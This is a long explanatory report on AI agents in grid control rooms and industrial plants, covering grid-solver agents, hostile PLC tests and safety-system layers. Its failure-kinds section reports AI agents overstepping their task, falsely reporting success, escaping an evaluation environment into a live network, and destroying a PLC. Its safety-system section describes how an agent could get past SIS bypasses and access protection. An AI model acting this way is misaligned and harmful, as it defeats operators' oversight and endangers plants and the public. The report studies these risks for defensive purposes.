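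The eight minutes for 500 requests is not comparable with the 40 hours, because staff still review the requests afterwards. Latitude Media reported that CAISO's first measure of success would be whether Genie reduced the total time operators spend on reviews. Khuhro gives no figure for that or for how often the agents miss a problem.

The number of missed conflicts matters more. If 2 per cent of 500 requests a night contained a real conflict and Genie flagged 95 per cent of those, it would miss one conflict every two nights on average. Asked about missed events at the conference, the panel recommended comparing the system with conventional methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. That defence works only if staff read the unflagged requests as carefully as before, which limits how much time the system can save. CAISO could measure the miss rate by planting known errors among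 real requests.

Khuhro calls some of Genie's agents "autonomous" because an event or another agent starts them, without a request from a person. They produce only analysis or alerts, which puts them on the first two rungs. Bad advice can still affect equipment, because a crew opens breakers once a person has approved the outage.

### Why agents call a power-flow solver

An operator who approves an outage needs to know where the electricity will go instead. It does not follow instructions or divide itself evenly. Between two points joined by parallel lines, it divides roughly in inverse proportion to each line's reactance *X*, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current:

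$$P_A = P \cdot \frac{X_B}{X_A + X_B}$$

Grid operators run contingency analysis, which removes one component at a time in a calculation and checks whether the remaining ones would be overloaded. For example, 900 MW might flow from a group of power stations to a city over two lines, A with a reactance of 10 ohms and B with 20 ohms. Line A then carries 600 MW and line B carries 300 MW. If line A is rated at 800 MW and line B at 750 MW, neither is overloaded. But if either line fails, the other has to carry all 900 MW, which exceeds its rating.

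A real grid has thousands of lines, and the full equations also include voltages and reactive power. A language model answering from memory might guess a plausible flow, but engineers have for decades used power-flow solvers that calculate it. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* likewise attributes the weakness to the way a language model predicts likely words, with no built-in understanding of how power flows.

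Agents from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) therefore call conventional solvers through the Model Context Protocol. In the example above, such an agent would work roughly as follows:

1. It retrieves the current grid model and asks the solver for the flows.
2. It asks for a contingency analysis, which shows that losing either line overloads the other.
3. It looks for power stations that can change their output, and proposes producing 200 MW less at the sending end and 200 MW more near the city.
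4. It runs the contingency analysis again. The two lines now carry 700 MW between them, so either could carry all of it alone.
5. It gives the proposal and the results to the operator.

Argonne National Laboratory's GridMind, a 2025 research prototype by Jin, Kim and Kwon, uses one agent to run a solver that finds the cheapest safe output for each power station and another to run contingency analysis. On standard test grids, every language model they tried returned correct solutions, and smaller models were about as accurate as larger ones. That makes sense if the solver does the arithmetic and the model only has to choose the right function and fill in its arguments.

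eGridGPT, a design from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly NREL), tests the model's suggested action on a digital twin, a running simulation of the grid, before an operator decides. Alarm tools at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities, help at an earlier step, when operators are trying to make sense of many alarms at once. Khuhro reports that EPRI's designs keep operational data separate from the model and can run on a utility's own computers.

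### Errors that a correct solver does not catch

GridMind's test grids are complete, consistent public data sets. In a control room, the grid changes and the data is spread across several databases, and most of the errors PNNL describes arise there.

An agent may use stale data. Suppose line B went out of service ten minutes ago, but the agent's snapshot of the grid is older than that. The solver will report 600 MW on line A, which is correct for that snapshot, but line A is actually carrying 900 MW and is over its rating. Ordinary code can prevent this by checking the time on every snapshot and blocking the solver from running on an old one.

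PNNL also found that language models invent data categories and write queries in the wrong language despite instructions. Those mistakes usually produce an error message, so a valid query for the wrong data is more dangerous. If the agent requests only the 500-kilovolt lines when a 230-kilovolt line is at risk, the list it receives will show no overloads. PNNL's remedy is a shared, standardized vocabulary for grid data, which should reduce such mistakes. Checking the number of lines returned would catch some of the rest.

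The summary can also omit contingencies. CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee Public Session* (2026) reports that each run of its conventional real-time analysis solves more than 10,000 contingencies. In 2025, the monthly average number of unsolved contingencies ranged from one to four. A contingency may go unsolved because of a numerical problem or bad data, or because the grid would have no stable operating point after that failure. An agent that reports only overloads would omit these cases, though one of them might be the most serious.

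Operators also have to deal with false warnings. CAISO's operators already filter out some voltage warnings because of known faults in the software that estimates the grid's current condition. Under a procedure planned for February 2026, operators have 15 minutes to show that a warning of an insecure grid is false. If they can't, they take preliminary action short of disconnecting customers, and after 30 minutes they declare the grid insecure. An agent could use the first 15 minutes to compare measurements and look for a faulty sensor, and its response time would hardly matter. But if it persuaded the operators to dismiss a real warning, they would lose the time for milder remedies.

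### Learning to run a power network

Reinforcement-learning agents have operated with much more autonomy, though in simulation. From 2019 the French transmission operator RTE organized a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs controlled a simulated grid without human help. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot et al., 2021) describes the 2020 edition.

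The simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps. At each step, demand and renewable output change, the agent picks an action, and a power-flow solver calculates the result. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects. If the grid can no longer supply its customers, the scenario ends in a blackout. In one track of the 2020 contest, a simulated opponent also disconnected lines without warning.

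The agent can open or close lines and change the output of power stations. It can also rearrange the connections in a substation, which typically has two busbars, the heavy conductors to which lines and generators connect. In the earlier example, suppose the 900 MW comes from two power stations producing 450 MW each. With everything on one busbar, line A carries 600 MW. If the agent puts one station and line A on the first busbar and the other station and line B on the second, each line carries 450 MW, and neither station has to change its output.

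This flexibility makes the problem hard. A substation with *n* connections and two busbars has 2ⁿ⁻¹ arrangements, or 2,048 for 12 connections, before ruling out those that leave something disconnected. The best arrangement at one substation also depends on how the others are arranged.

The contest measured the cost of each scenario roughly as

$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{t_b} (\ell_t + r_t) + \sum_{t=t_b+1}^{T} \beta\, p_t\, D_t$$

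Here ℓ is the cost of energy lost in the lines and *r* is the cost of changing power stations' output. The second sum applies only after a blackout at step *t_b*. It is the cost of the demand *D* that the agent fails to supply from then until the scenario's planned end, charged at the electricity price *p* times a penalty factor β. An early blackout therefore costs far more than inefficient operation.

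The winning methods combined a trained network with other techniques. The agent that Yoon and colleagues describe in *Winning the L2RPN Challenge* (2021) acted only when a line approached its limit. Its network chose a target arrangement of the substations, and a simpler rule set the order in which to change them. Dorfer and colleagues won in 2022 with a method based on AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Their agent searched possible sequences of actions, using a simulator to predict the results. In their tests, it reduced the changes that power stations had to make to their output by 60 per cent on average. As with the language-model agents, a learned component narrowed the options and a solver calculated the consequences.

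Several limitations kept these agents from controlling real switches. In the simulations, breakers always worked, measurements were accurate, and the solver calculated only the steady state after each action, not the disturbance in between. The test grids had at most a little over a hundred substations, while a national grid has thousands. The scoring also rewarded keeping the grid running, so an agent could score well while spending days in configurations where a single failure would have caused a blackout. Real operators have to avoid such configurations. RTE addressed part of this in 2021 by requiring agents to warn a human operator before they got into trouble. Each agent had a limited number of warnings, so it could not raise the alarm at every step.

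The idea has since reached control rooms in tools that advise staff. In 2024, TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, described a tool called GridOptions that finds useful ways to rearrange substations for the next day, and planners decide which of them to use.

A Chinese project came closer to direct control. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao et al., 2020) describes a prototype installed in the control centre of State Grid's Jiangsu company. The prototype exchanged data with the centre's main software every five minutes and calculated settings to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. Tests on snapshots of the real grid gave good evidence that it could find suitable settings quickly, but they did not show that the settings reached generators without a person's approval.

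### Whether a language model has commanded a grid alone

None of these projects has documented a language model issuing a switching or dispatch command on a live grid without human approval. The systems that act without approval do so in a simulator, and they aren't language models.

| System | What it may do | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| Genie at CAISO | Reads outage data, flags problems, suggests next steps | 1 and 2 |
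| PNNL's agents, GridMind | Run solvers and recommend actions | 1 and 2 |
| eGridGPT | Simulates an action and proposes it | 2 |
| GridOptions at TenneT | Proposes substation arrangements | 2 |
| Jiangsu voltage prototype | Calculates voltage settings | At least 2 |
| Agents in RTE's contests | Move generation, switch lines, rearrange substations | 3 and 4, in simulation only |

State Grid and China Southern Grid, which together run nearly all of China's grid, have announced their own language models. Claims that such a model dispatches power unattended should count as unverified unless the company publishes which commands the model can send, how many it has sent, and how often people or other software blocked them. "Dispatch" can mean drafting an order for an operator or sending one to a power station, which involves more autonomy.

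PJM, the largest American grid operator, works with Google's Tapestry project on applications to connect new power stations, which is planning work done months or years ahead of operation. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding tools closer to the control room, including real-time support for operators. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) plans to test Amazon's systems in a replica of a control centre, using scenarios such as choosing where to cut power during a wildfire.

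In August 2026, wildfires around Spokane, in Washington State, forced several transmission lines out of service. *CEO report* (Mainzer, 2026) describes how RC West's staff ran studies, looked for ways to relieve the remaining lines and coordinated the disconnection of customers. They weighed the risk to the grid against the danger to people who would lose electricity during a fire. A solver-backed agent could have calculated how many megawatts to disconnect and compared the options quickly. But choosing the district that could most safely go without power depended on facts that a grid model doesn't contain, such as where people were evacuating.

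An expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. Without that record, an engineer investigating a bad recommendation cannot tell whether the cause was outdated data, a wrong query or a mistake in the model's reasoning. EPRI has started an initiative to standardize such evidence. It includes templates for documenting risks and an open-source toolkit for assessing a system before operational use. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists PJM among the founding members, but not CAISO or ERCOT, the Texas grid operator.

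An agent that performs well in one control room could still cause problems in others. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of simulations in which researchers gave AI to a growing number of grid operators. The whole grid began to perform worse, because operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to those actions. The finding comes from a working paper and a simulated grid, so the effect may differ in size on a real grid. The trials described in this section would not reveal it, because they test an agent with one operator at a time.

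## How agents fail when their actions are physical

The agents in grid control rooms only give advice, so a person can catch a mistake before it affects equipment. An agent with write access can misread the same data and start a motor or move a valve as a result. Its failures fall into five broad kinds, and a check that catches one kind can easily miss another.

### Five kinds of failure

An agent can act on incorrect information about the plant. Suppose a fitter closes the hand valve on a pump's outlet and forgets to record it. The agent's data still show an open route, so the agent starts the pump, which churns and heats the same few litres of water until its seals fail. The information can also become inaccurate slowly, as pumps wear and pipes clog. CISA and its partner agencies identify this kind of drift as a significant risk of using AI in operational technology.

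An action can also be right but come at the wrong time. When a deep-well pump stops, the water in the pipe above it can run back down and spin the pump backwards. If the motor starts before the spinning ends, the shaft can break. The same command would have restored the supply a few minutes later, but an agent that has read only the pressure and the demand would not know to wait.

An agent can also do damage by repeating a command. Software often resends a request when the reply is lost, which is harmless if the request only reads data. But if an agent orders a dosing pump to add 20 litres of chlorine solution and the confirmation is lost, resending the order adds another 20. The plant can prevent this by numbering each order and having the PLC ignore any order it has already carried out. Numbering doesn't help with a motor that fails to start, because each new attempt is a new order. A large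 motor draws several times its normal current as it starts, which heats the windings, so manufacturers limit the number of starts per hour. An agent that tries five more times in quick succession can burn out the motor, even though any one of those commands would have been reasonable.

An agent may also go beyond its task. An agent asked to find out why a town's water pressure drops every evening might close a valve for a minute to test a theory. Even if the theory is correct, the agent has experimented on the town's water supply without permission. In a similar case outside industrial control, OpenAI agents under evaluation in July 2026 left their test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the incident as a complete intrusion by an autonomous model.

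The last kind of failure is a false report of success. The agent writes "start" to the PLC, the PLC accepts the value, and the agent tells the operator that pump 2 is running. But someone has left the switch on the panel in the local position, so the motor has not moved. A flow meter would reveal the problem, but reading the value back would not, because the PLC has stored what the agent wrote.

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons why an accepted write may have no effect. It may go to a variable that the process doesn't use, the PLC's program may overwrite it, or the change may be too small. Agents can notice such failures if they check the result, but an agent that doesn't check could report the job as done. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a model that edited the wrong version of an operator's screen, saw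 that the displays had not changed, and found the right one.

### Why there is often no undo

Restoring the old value in a PLC does not undo physical damage, such as the burst pipe at the pumping station. Even when a process can return to its earlier state, returning may take much longer than the original change did. One of the simulated processes in the study by Zhou and colleagues is a heater that gains about 2°C a second at full power. At 130°C, with the power and the cooling fan both off, it loses only about 0.1°C a second. If an agent runs the heater at full power for ten seconds too long before switching it off, the extra 20°C takes more than three minutes to disappear. The fan would shorten this to about 13 seconds, but only if it works and the agent or the PLC turns it on.

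An agent that controls physical equipment can cause damage that lasts until someone repairs it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder who forced valves open in the refrigeration system of an Israeli food producer. Liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system, partly because the replacement compressors did not match the originals. Investigators blame a hostile group, not an AI agent, but an agent that moved the same valves by mistake would have caused the same damage.

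An agent has already destroyed a controller by mistake. In September 2026 the security company Forescout described an experiment in which a researcher used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to adapt an existing attack from one model of WAGO PLC to another. The adapted attack worked, but only after the researcher had repeatedly corrected the agent. The last stage alone took eight and a half hours and cost $535.74 in model usage. The researcher then asked Claude to extend the attack. One of the programs it tested overwrote part of the PLC's permanent memory, and the PLC never worked again.

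Nobody had asked the agent to destroy the PLC. It was still working out the memory layout and acted on a mistaken understanding of the equipment, and the researcher had no debugging access that might have shown the danger earlier. A backup of the control program would not have helped, since the PLC could no longer run it. Forescout considers this kind of accident, in which an authorized agent takes a wrong action, a more immediate risk than an agent deciding by itself to attack a controller.

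### What agents have achieved when told to do harm

The experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives the most detailed figures. They connected four real, commercial PLCs to simulated processes: a tank, a heater, a heated tank and a group of four linked tanks. The PLCs ran their own control programs, while software calculated how the levels and temperatures would respond.

Each agent received network access to one PLC, a description of the process and a harmful goal, such as keeping a tank more than 85 per cent full. It did not receive the PLC's program or a list of its variables. To succeed, it had to keep the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds, within 100 actions and one hour. Each of five language models tried all 16 combinations of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs.

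| Stage | Runs that reached it |
|---|---|
| The agent found the PLC's communication service | 191 |
| It read valid data | 142 |
| The PLC accepted a write | 141 |
| The PLC accepted a write to a variable that the process uses | 137 |
| The process stayed in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| The process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The overall success rate was 31 per cent. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, while the other four models each succeeded in 5 to 15. Even GPT-5.5 was not fully consistent, succeeding in all three runs for only 9 of the 16 combinations.

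Zhou and colleagues deliberately left the PLCs writable, so almost every agent that could read data could also change it. In 62 runs, the agent wrote to a relevant variable but did not achieve the goal. The PLC's own control held the process steady in some of these runs, but in 40 the process spent at least five seconds in an abnormal state. An agent could therefore fail at its task and still disturb the plant.

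In a separate comparison of 90 matched runs, Zhou and colleagues found that letting agents see more of the process's internal readings raised the share of relevant writes that led to the harmful goal from 44 to 64 per cent. An honest agent would presumably benefit from the same readings, because they would help it notice when an action had gone wrong. Hiding data from agents would therefore hinder attackers but could also make accidents more likely. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping detailed monitoring available to operators without including write permission in that access.

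The experiment could not include damage to equipment, and no operators were present to step in. Booz Allen, an American consultancy, tested models on moving machinery in an isolated laboratory copy of a factory, which had hundreds of devices, including a motor drive and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security, the models met all eight of the company's objectives. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from breaching the outer edge of the network to acting inside the control zone. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm and moved it. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start, much as the switch on the pumping station's panel would.

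The models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, so the test shows that they could prepare such actions but not which ones they would have taken without approval. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek account of the study, describes the October 2026 findings as preliminary. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Factory Is Still Running* adds that Booz Allen chose the objectives itself and did not name the models. It says other laboratories would have to repeat the work to establish how widely the results apply.

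In May 2026 the security company Dragos reported that an unidentified intruder had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organizations, including a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that Claude identified a system connected to the utility's operations as a potentially critical target and looked for ways to reach it. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had compromised any control system.

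Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack* quotes a Dragos analyst as saying that the intruder had not originally aimed to attack operational technology. The model helped find a target its user had not set out to reach. Even without an attacker, an assistant that an office uses to list its computers might come across a SCADA gateway and start examining it.

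Three of these accounts come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. Forescout sells security products, and Booz Allen's *OT Cybersecurity for Business* and Dragos' *Your Partner in OT Cybersecurity* advertise services for industrial plants. Alarming results help these companies find customers, and each chose what to publish. Forescout's account is more credible than most such reports because parts of it run against the company's interest. Forescout concedes that the researcher might have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI, and without losing the PLC.

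### From hostile tests to honest work

In a hostile test, a run succeeds when the model causes the intended harm. GPT-5.5's 79 per cent therefore measures how well it performs a difficult task, not how often it would damage a plant in ordinary work. An agent doing legitimate work needs the same skills, such as finding the right variable, watching the effect and correcting the next step. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached the harmful goal in only 10 per cent of its runs, but a low score does not make a model safe, because a model that struggles to overfill a tank on purpose could still do so by accident.

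Some findings from hostile tests also apply to honest agents, because a PLC responds to a command in the same way whatever the reason for it. In the single-tank process, the harmful state began at 85 per cent full, but the protective logic activated only at 90. An agent that chose a bad setpoint by mistake could leave the tank at 87 per cent without triggering that logic. Hostile tests are therefore a good way to find out which harmful states a plant's controls permit.

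Capability tests are a poor way to estimate how often an agent would reach the same outcome in real use, because testers usually create favourable conditions to find the limits of a model's ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) covers a test by the UK's AI Security Institute on a simulated office network, in which two OpenAI models reached their goal in every completed run. The institute noted that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that a configuration error had given the models a better starting position than intended.

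Such results also become outdated quickly. In that test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the network that both newer models solved. Error rates in routine work could rise or fall just as sharply between versions.

### A log that would give the error rate

Before giving an agent write access, an operator needs to know how often its actions go wrong in routine work. None of the tests and deployments described so far has measured this rate for an agent with write access in a working plant. The nearest results are the 49 correct commands out of 50 on a Siemens PLC and the simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman plant. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (July 2026) introduced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and OT. A testbed could run thousands of ordinary tasks, but a working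 plant would still have faults and interruptions that nobody had simulated.

Lists of incidents cannot show how often agents' commands cause failures, because they leave out the commands that caused no trouble. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026) records the PLC destroyed in Forescout's test, but that could be one failure in a hundred commands or one in ten million. Grid companies know the error rate of their relays because they count correct operations as well as mistakes.

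For each kind of failure *k*, a plant would need

$$r_k = \frac{E_k}{N}$$

where *E* is the number of actions with that failure and *N* is the number of actions the agent attempted. *N* has to include commands that a limit or an interlock blocked. Otherwise an agent that constantly ran into its limits would look as careful as one that never approached them.

Each kind of failure also needs its own evidence:

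| Failure | What the log has to contain |
|---|---|
| Wrong picture of the plant | The readings the agent used, with their times, and a separate measurement of the same things |
| Right action at the wrong time | The times of the decision and the physical effect, and the equipment's condition at that moment |
| Repeated physical effect | A number for each intended action, and how many times the equipment carried it out |
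| Action outside the task | The operator's original request and every attempted command |
| False report of success | The agent's report and a measurement of the process afterwards |

Zhou and colleagues collected much of this. They kept records, outside the agent's control, of its actions, the network traffic, the PLC's variables and the state of the process. They scored each run by fixed rules that didn't rely on the agent's own account of its progress. A plant could keep the same four records and add the operator's request and the agent's final report. Scoring would take more work, because routine jobs rarely have a single measurable goal. Engineers would have to judge a random sample of actions, ideally without knowing whether an agent or a person had taken them.

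A single average error rate could hide the errors that matter. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions in a year and gets 20 wrong, a rate of 0.2 per cent. Of those actions, 9,800 were small setpoint changes in normal conditions, with 6 errors. The other 200 were commands during alarms, with 14 errors, a rate of 7 per cent. The plant should therefore report error rates separately for each level of access, and for normal and abnormal conditions.

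A log of actions also omits those the agent should have taken but didn't. To find them, the plant has to record every alarm and every time software called the agent, even if the agent then took no action. The log should include human operators' commands too, because a rate of 7 per cent during alarms could be better or worse than theirs.

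## Safety instrumented systems and physical interlocks

Nobody has measured how often an agent with write access makes mistakes in routine work. Supporters of write access can argue that the error rate hardly matters, because refineries and pipelines already have separate devices that act when the controls fail. If those devices work regardless of what caused the upset, the plant will stay safe even if an agent makes mistakes.

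IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires designers to expect control failures. Its first edition, IEC (2003), does not allow them to assume that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Whether safety devices can protect a plant from an agent's errors therefore depends on how many failures the devices can handle and whether the agent can disable them.

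### The layers between a wrong command and a burst pipe

Suppose a valve closes on an oil pipeline while the pumps upstream keep running. As the pressure rises, five layers can act in turn:

1. Basic control. The PLC slows the pumps when the pressure passes its setpoint.
2. Alarm and operator. A person hears the alarm and stops the pumps.
3. The safety instrumented system (SIS). At a higher limit, its own sensors and logic cut power to the pumps.
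4. The relief valve. At a higher pressure still, the valve opens and lets oil flow into a tank.
5. Containment. If the pipe bursts anyway, a wall around the station holds the oil.

A layer counts as independent only if it works whatever caused the upset and whether or not the other layers work. Engineers rate each one by its probability of failure on demand (PFD). The difficulty with a SIS is that it does nothing in normal operation, so it can break without anyone noticing. If a sensor freezes in March, the fault may stay hidden until the next test or the next upset. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, accordingly define the PFD as an average over the interval between tests. For a simple SIS with λ hidden dangerous failures a year and *T* years between tests, it is roughly

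$$PFD = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

The formula divides by two because, on average, a fault that arises at a random moment stays hidden for half the test interval. A SIS that fails dangerously 0.02 times a year and is tested yearly has a PFD of 0.01. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, restricts the formula to devices that face no more than one demand a year and no more than two demands between tests.

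The standard groups safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for rare demands and another for frequent or continuous ones:

| Level | PFD, for rare demands | Time between dangerous failures, for frequent demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
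| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Unless engineers build control software to the safety standards, the IEC does not let them claim that it reduces risk by a factor of 10 or more. The code that checks an agent's commands would normally fall under this limit, however well it performs in trials. Schall tested such code on 43 specially written proposals, which are too few to establish a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. Establishing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 independent trials without a miss.

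### Interlocks that software cannot change

Engineers can build an interlock in code or as a physical device. One line of PLC code can prevent a pump from starting while its outlet valve is closed, but an agent on the fifth rung of the ladder of access can delete that line.

Commands to a PLC cannot change the settings of a relief valve, a mechanical stop or a hard-wired trip. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure overcomes it, and someone has to use a wrench to change the pressure at which the valve opens. A mechanical stop is a piece of metal that prevents a valve from moving past a certain point. In a hard-wired trip, a pressure switch sits in the circuit that powers a pump's starter, so high pressure breaks the circuit and stops the pump.

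Plants still use programmed safety logic because physical devices can do only simple things. An SIS can compare readings from three pressure sensors and act only when at least two are above the limit, which avoids many false trips. It can also apply a different limit during start-up, whereas a relief valve always opens at the same pressure.

Physical devices can also fail. Wax can plug a relief valve, or a fitter can close the hand valve beneath it and forget to reopen it. A relief valve's capacity also depends on the designer's assumptions. Suppose the designer sized it for the flow of two pumps because the third is a spare that operators never run with the others. An agent that starts all three can exceed the relief valve's capacity without having any access to it.

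Where possible, it is safer to remove a hazard than to rely on a safety instrumented system (SIS) to control it. If the pumps cannot produce more pressure than the pipe can withstand, no speed setting will burst the pipe, although a valve that closes too fast could still cause a surge. IEC recommends making processes inherently safe in this way where practicable. It also normally requires a manual means of shutdown, such as an emergency stop button, that does not depend on the SIS's logic.

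### What happens when the agent causes more upsets

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not describe a real pipeline. An upset that could burst the pipe occurs 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to stop one upset in ten, and the SIS and the relief valve each have a PFD of 0.01. Basic control earns no credit because its failure is what causes the upset, and containment earns none because it does not prevent the burst. The pipe then bursts at a rate of

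$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000001$$

or one in a million a year.

Now suppose an agent takes over basic control and causes 12 upsets a year. Even a careful agent could cause that many. If it makes a decision every 15 minutes, or about 35,000 a year, only one in 2,900 leads to an upset. The operator layer no longer gets any credit, because the agent also handles the alarms and is likely to respond to an upset with the same misunderstanding that caused it.

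Multiplying the remaining numbers gives 12 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1.2 in 1,000 a year. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, explains why this method fails when demands are frequent. An upset can get past the SIS only if the SIS has already failed, and this one fails dangerously 0.02 times a year. With an upset every month, one of them will almost certainly expose the fault before the yearly test does. But if engineers then repair the SIS, each failure lets only one upset through. King gives the rate at which upsets get past a simple SIS as

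$$H = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-DT/2}\right)$$

where *D* is the number of upsets a year that reach it. With 12 upsets and yearly tests, the bracket equals 0.998, so *H* is almost exactly the SIS's own failure rate of 0.02 a year. The relief valve stops all but one in a hundred of these, which leaves 2 bursts in 10,000 years. That is 200 times worse than before the agent arrived.

| Upsets a year | Who handles the alarms | Upsets a year reaching the SIS | Bursts per million years, by multiplying | Bursts per million years, by King's formula |
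|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Operator | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | Agent | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | Operator | 1.2 | 120 | 90 |
| 12 | Agent | 12 | 1,200 | 200 |

Returning the alarms to the operator would roughly halve the risk. Halving the agent's errors would barely help, because with six upsets a year the risk falls by only about 5 per cent. The agent's reliability starts to make a large difference again at around one upset a year. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was back to the original 0.1 upsets a year would take about 30 years without an upset.

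The calculation assumes that upsets occur at random, that the yearly test finds every fault, and that nothing disables the SIS and the relief valve together. It also assumes that someone repairs the SIS after the first upset it misses. I would trust this last assumption least if the agent handles the alarms. The relief valve will usually have prevented any damage, so the only sign may be a message to the agent. If nobody acts on that message, the SIS stays broken for another six months on average, and about six upsets reach the relief valve instead of one. The risk could then approach the 1.2 in 1,000 that multiplication gave.

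Engineers have designed for frequent demands before. King describes an oil and gas project in which operators expected a drum's high-pressure protection to face about 22 demands a year. A SIL 1 function was still enough to meet a target of one explosion in a million years, partly because two mechanical devices, each with a PFD of 0.01, would act if it failed. A second relief valve on the pipeline would likewise reduce the risk from 2 in 10,000 to 2 in a million, provided the same wax could not plug both valves.

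More frequent testing helps less. Monthly tests would reduce the risk to about 8 in 100,000 but would also wear out the equipment. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, calculated that a flare system facing 20 demands a year would need a test every ten days to meet its PFD target. They consider very frequent testing unrealistic and suggest giving some credit for times the system responds correctly to a real demand.

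An agent can also put a SIS out of compliance without changing anything in it, by causing demands on it more often. As Lundteigen and colleagues explain, IEC 61511 treats more than one demand a year as high demand. A single device is enough for a SIL 2 function below that rate, but above it the function has to keep working after any one device fails, which usually means installing a second device.

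The IEC requires plants to compare the actual number of demands on the safety instrumented system (SIS) with the number their designers assumed. In the original example, only one upset in 100 years should reach the SIS, so two upsets in the agent's first month would justify withdrawing its write access. The protection layers can safely handle the errors of an agent that fails about as rarely as the controls it replaces, but the agent in this example fails 120 times as often.

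### How the layers lose their independence

These figures hold only if the agent's mistake leaves the SIS intact. Suppose that in one upset out of a hundred, the agent has also disabled the SIS, perhaps by bypassing a trip for maintenance and forgetting to restore it. With 12 upsets a year, an average of 0.12 a year would go straight to the relief valve. That would add 1.2 bursts per 1,000 years, six times as many as from all the other upsets together.

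IEC requires enough separation that the control system cannot compromise the SIS. If one system runs both safety and other functions, programming access to the other functions must not be able to cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions. This is a useful test for any agent that can edit control programs. For SIL 2 functions that run on an ordinary industrial PLC chosen for its good record, the first edition also rules out artificial intelligence within the PLC. That rule is narrow, but it is consistent with the cybersecurity agencies' advice to keep language models out of safety decisions.

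Sensors are a common weak point. If the PLC and the SIS share a pressure transmitter that freezes at a low reading, the agent may speed up the pumps while the SIS detects nothing wrong. The IEC allows this sharing only if an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable. It also calls for write protection on sensors that engineers can adjust remotely, unless a safety review permits changes. Without write protection, an agent that rescales a transmitter to correct a suspicious reading could also shift the pressure at which the SIS trips.

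A shared engineering workstation can also connect the control system to the safety instrumented system (SIS). The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes designs ranging from separate networks, workstations and controllers, often from different suppliers, to a single controller that runs both systems. Intermediate designs, which were becoming more common, keep separate controllers but may share a network and an engineering workstation. The shared workstation normally has access protection to prevent inadvertent changes to the SIS, but an agent running in the session of an engineer already logged in to both systems would be past that protection. IEC accepts either a key lock or a password on the switches that bypass a SIS. Only the key lock would stop an agent that had inherited an engineer's passwords, because a person has to turn the key.

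A separate device is also useless if nobody keeps it working. On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing by pipeline into a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England. *Buncefield*, a report by Britain's major-hazard regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, describes how the tank's gauge stuck at 03:05. The tank had three high-level alarms, but all relied on that gauge, so none sounded. An independent switch that should have closed the valves on the incoming pipelines also failed, and at 05:37 petrol began to overflow. The vapour exploded shortly after 06:00, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that burned for five days. The containment walls leaked, and fuel and firefighting chemicals reached the groundwater.

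The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering and left it off, so after a test the lever could stay in or fall into a position that disabled the switch. The formula for probability of failure on demand (PFD) assumes that a test leaves the device in working order, but this test could disable it. The screen also had an emergency stop button that nobody had connected to the valves.

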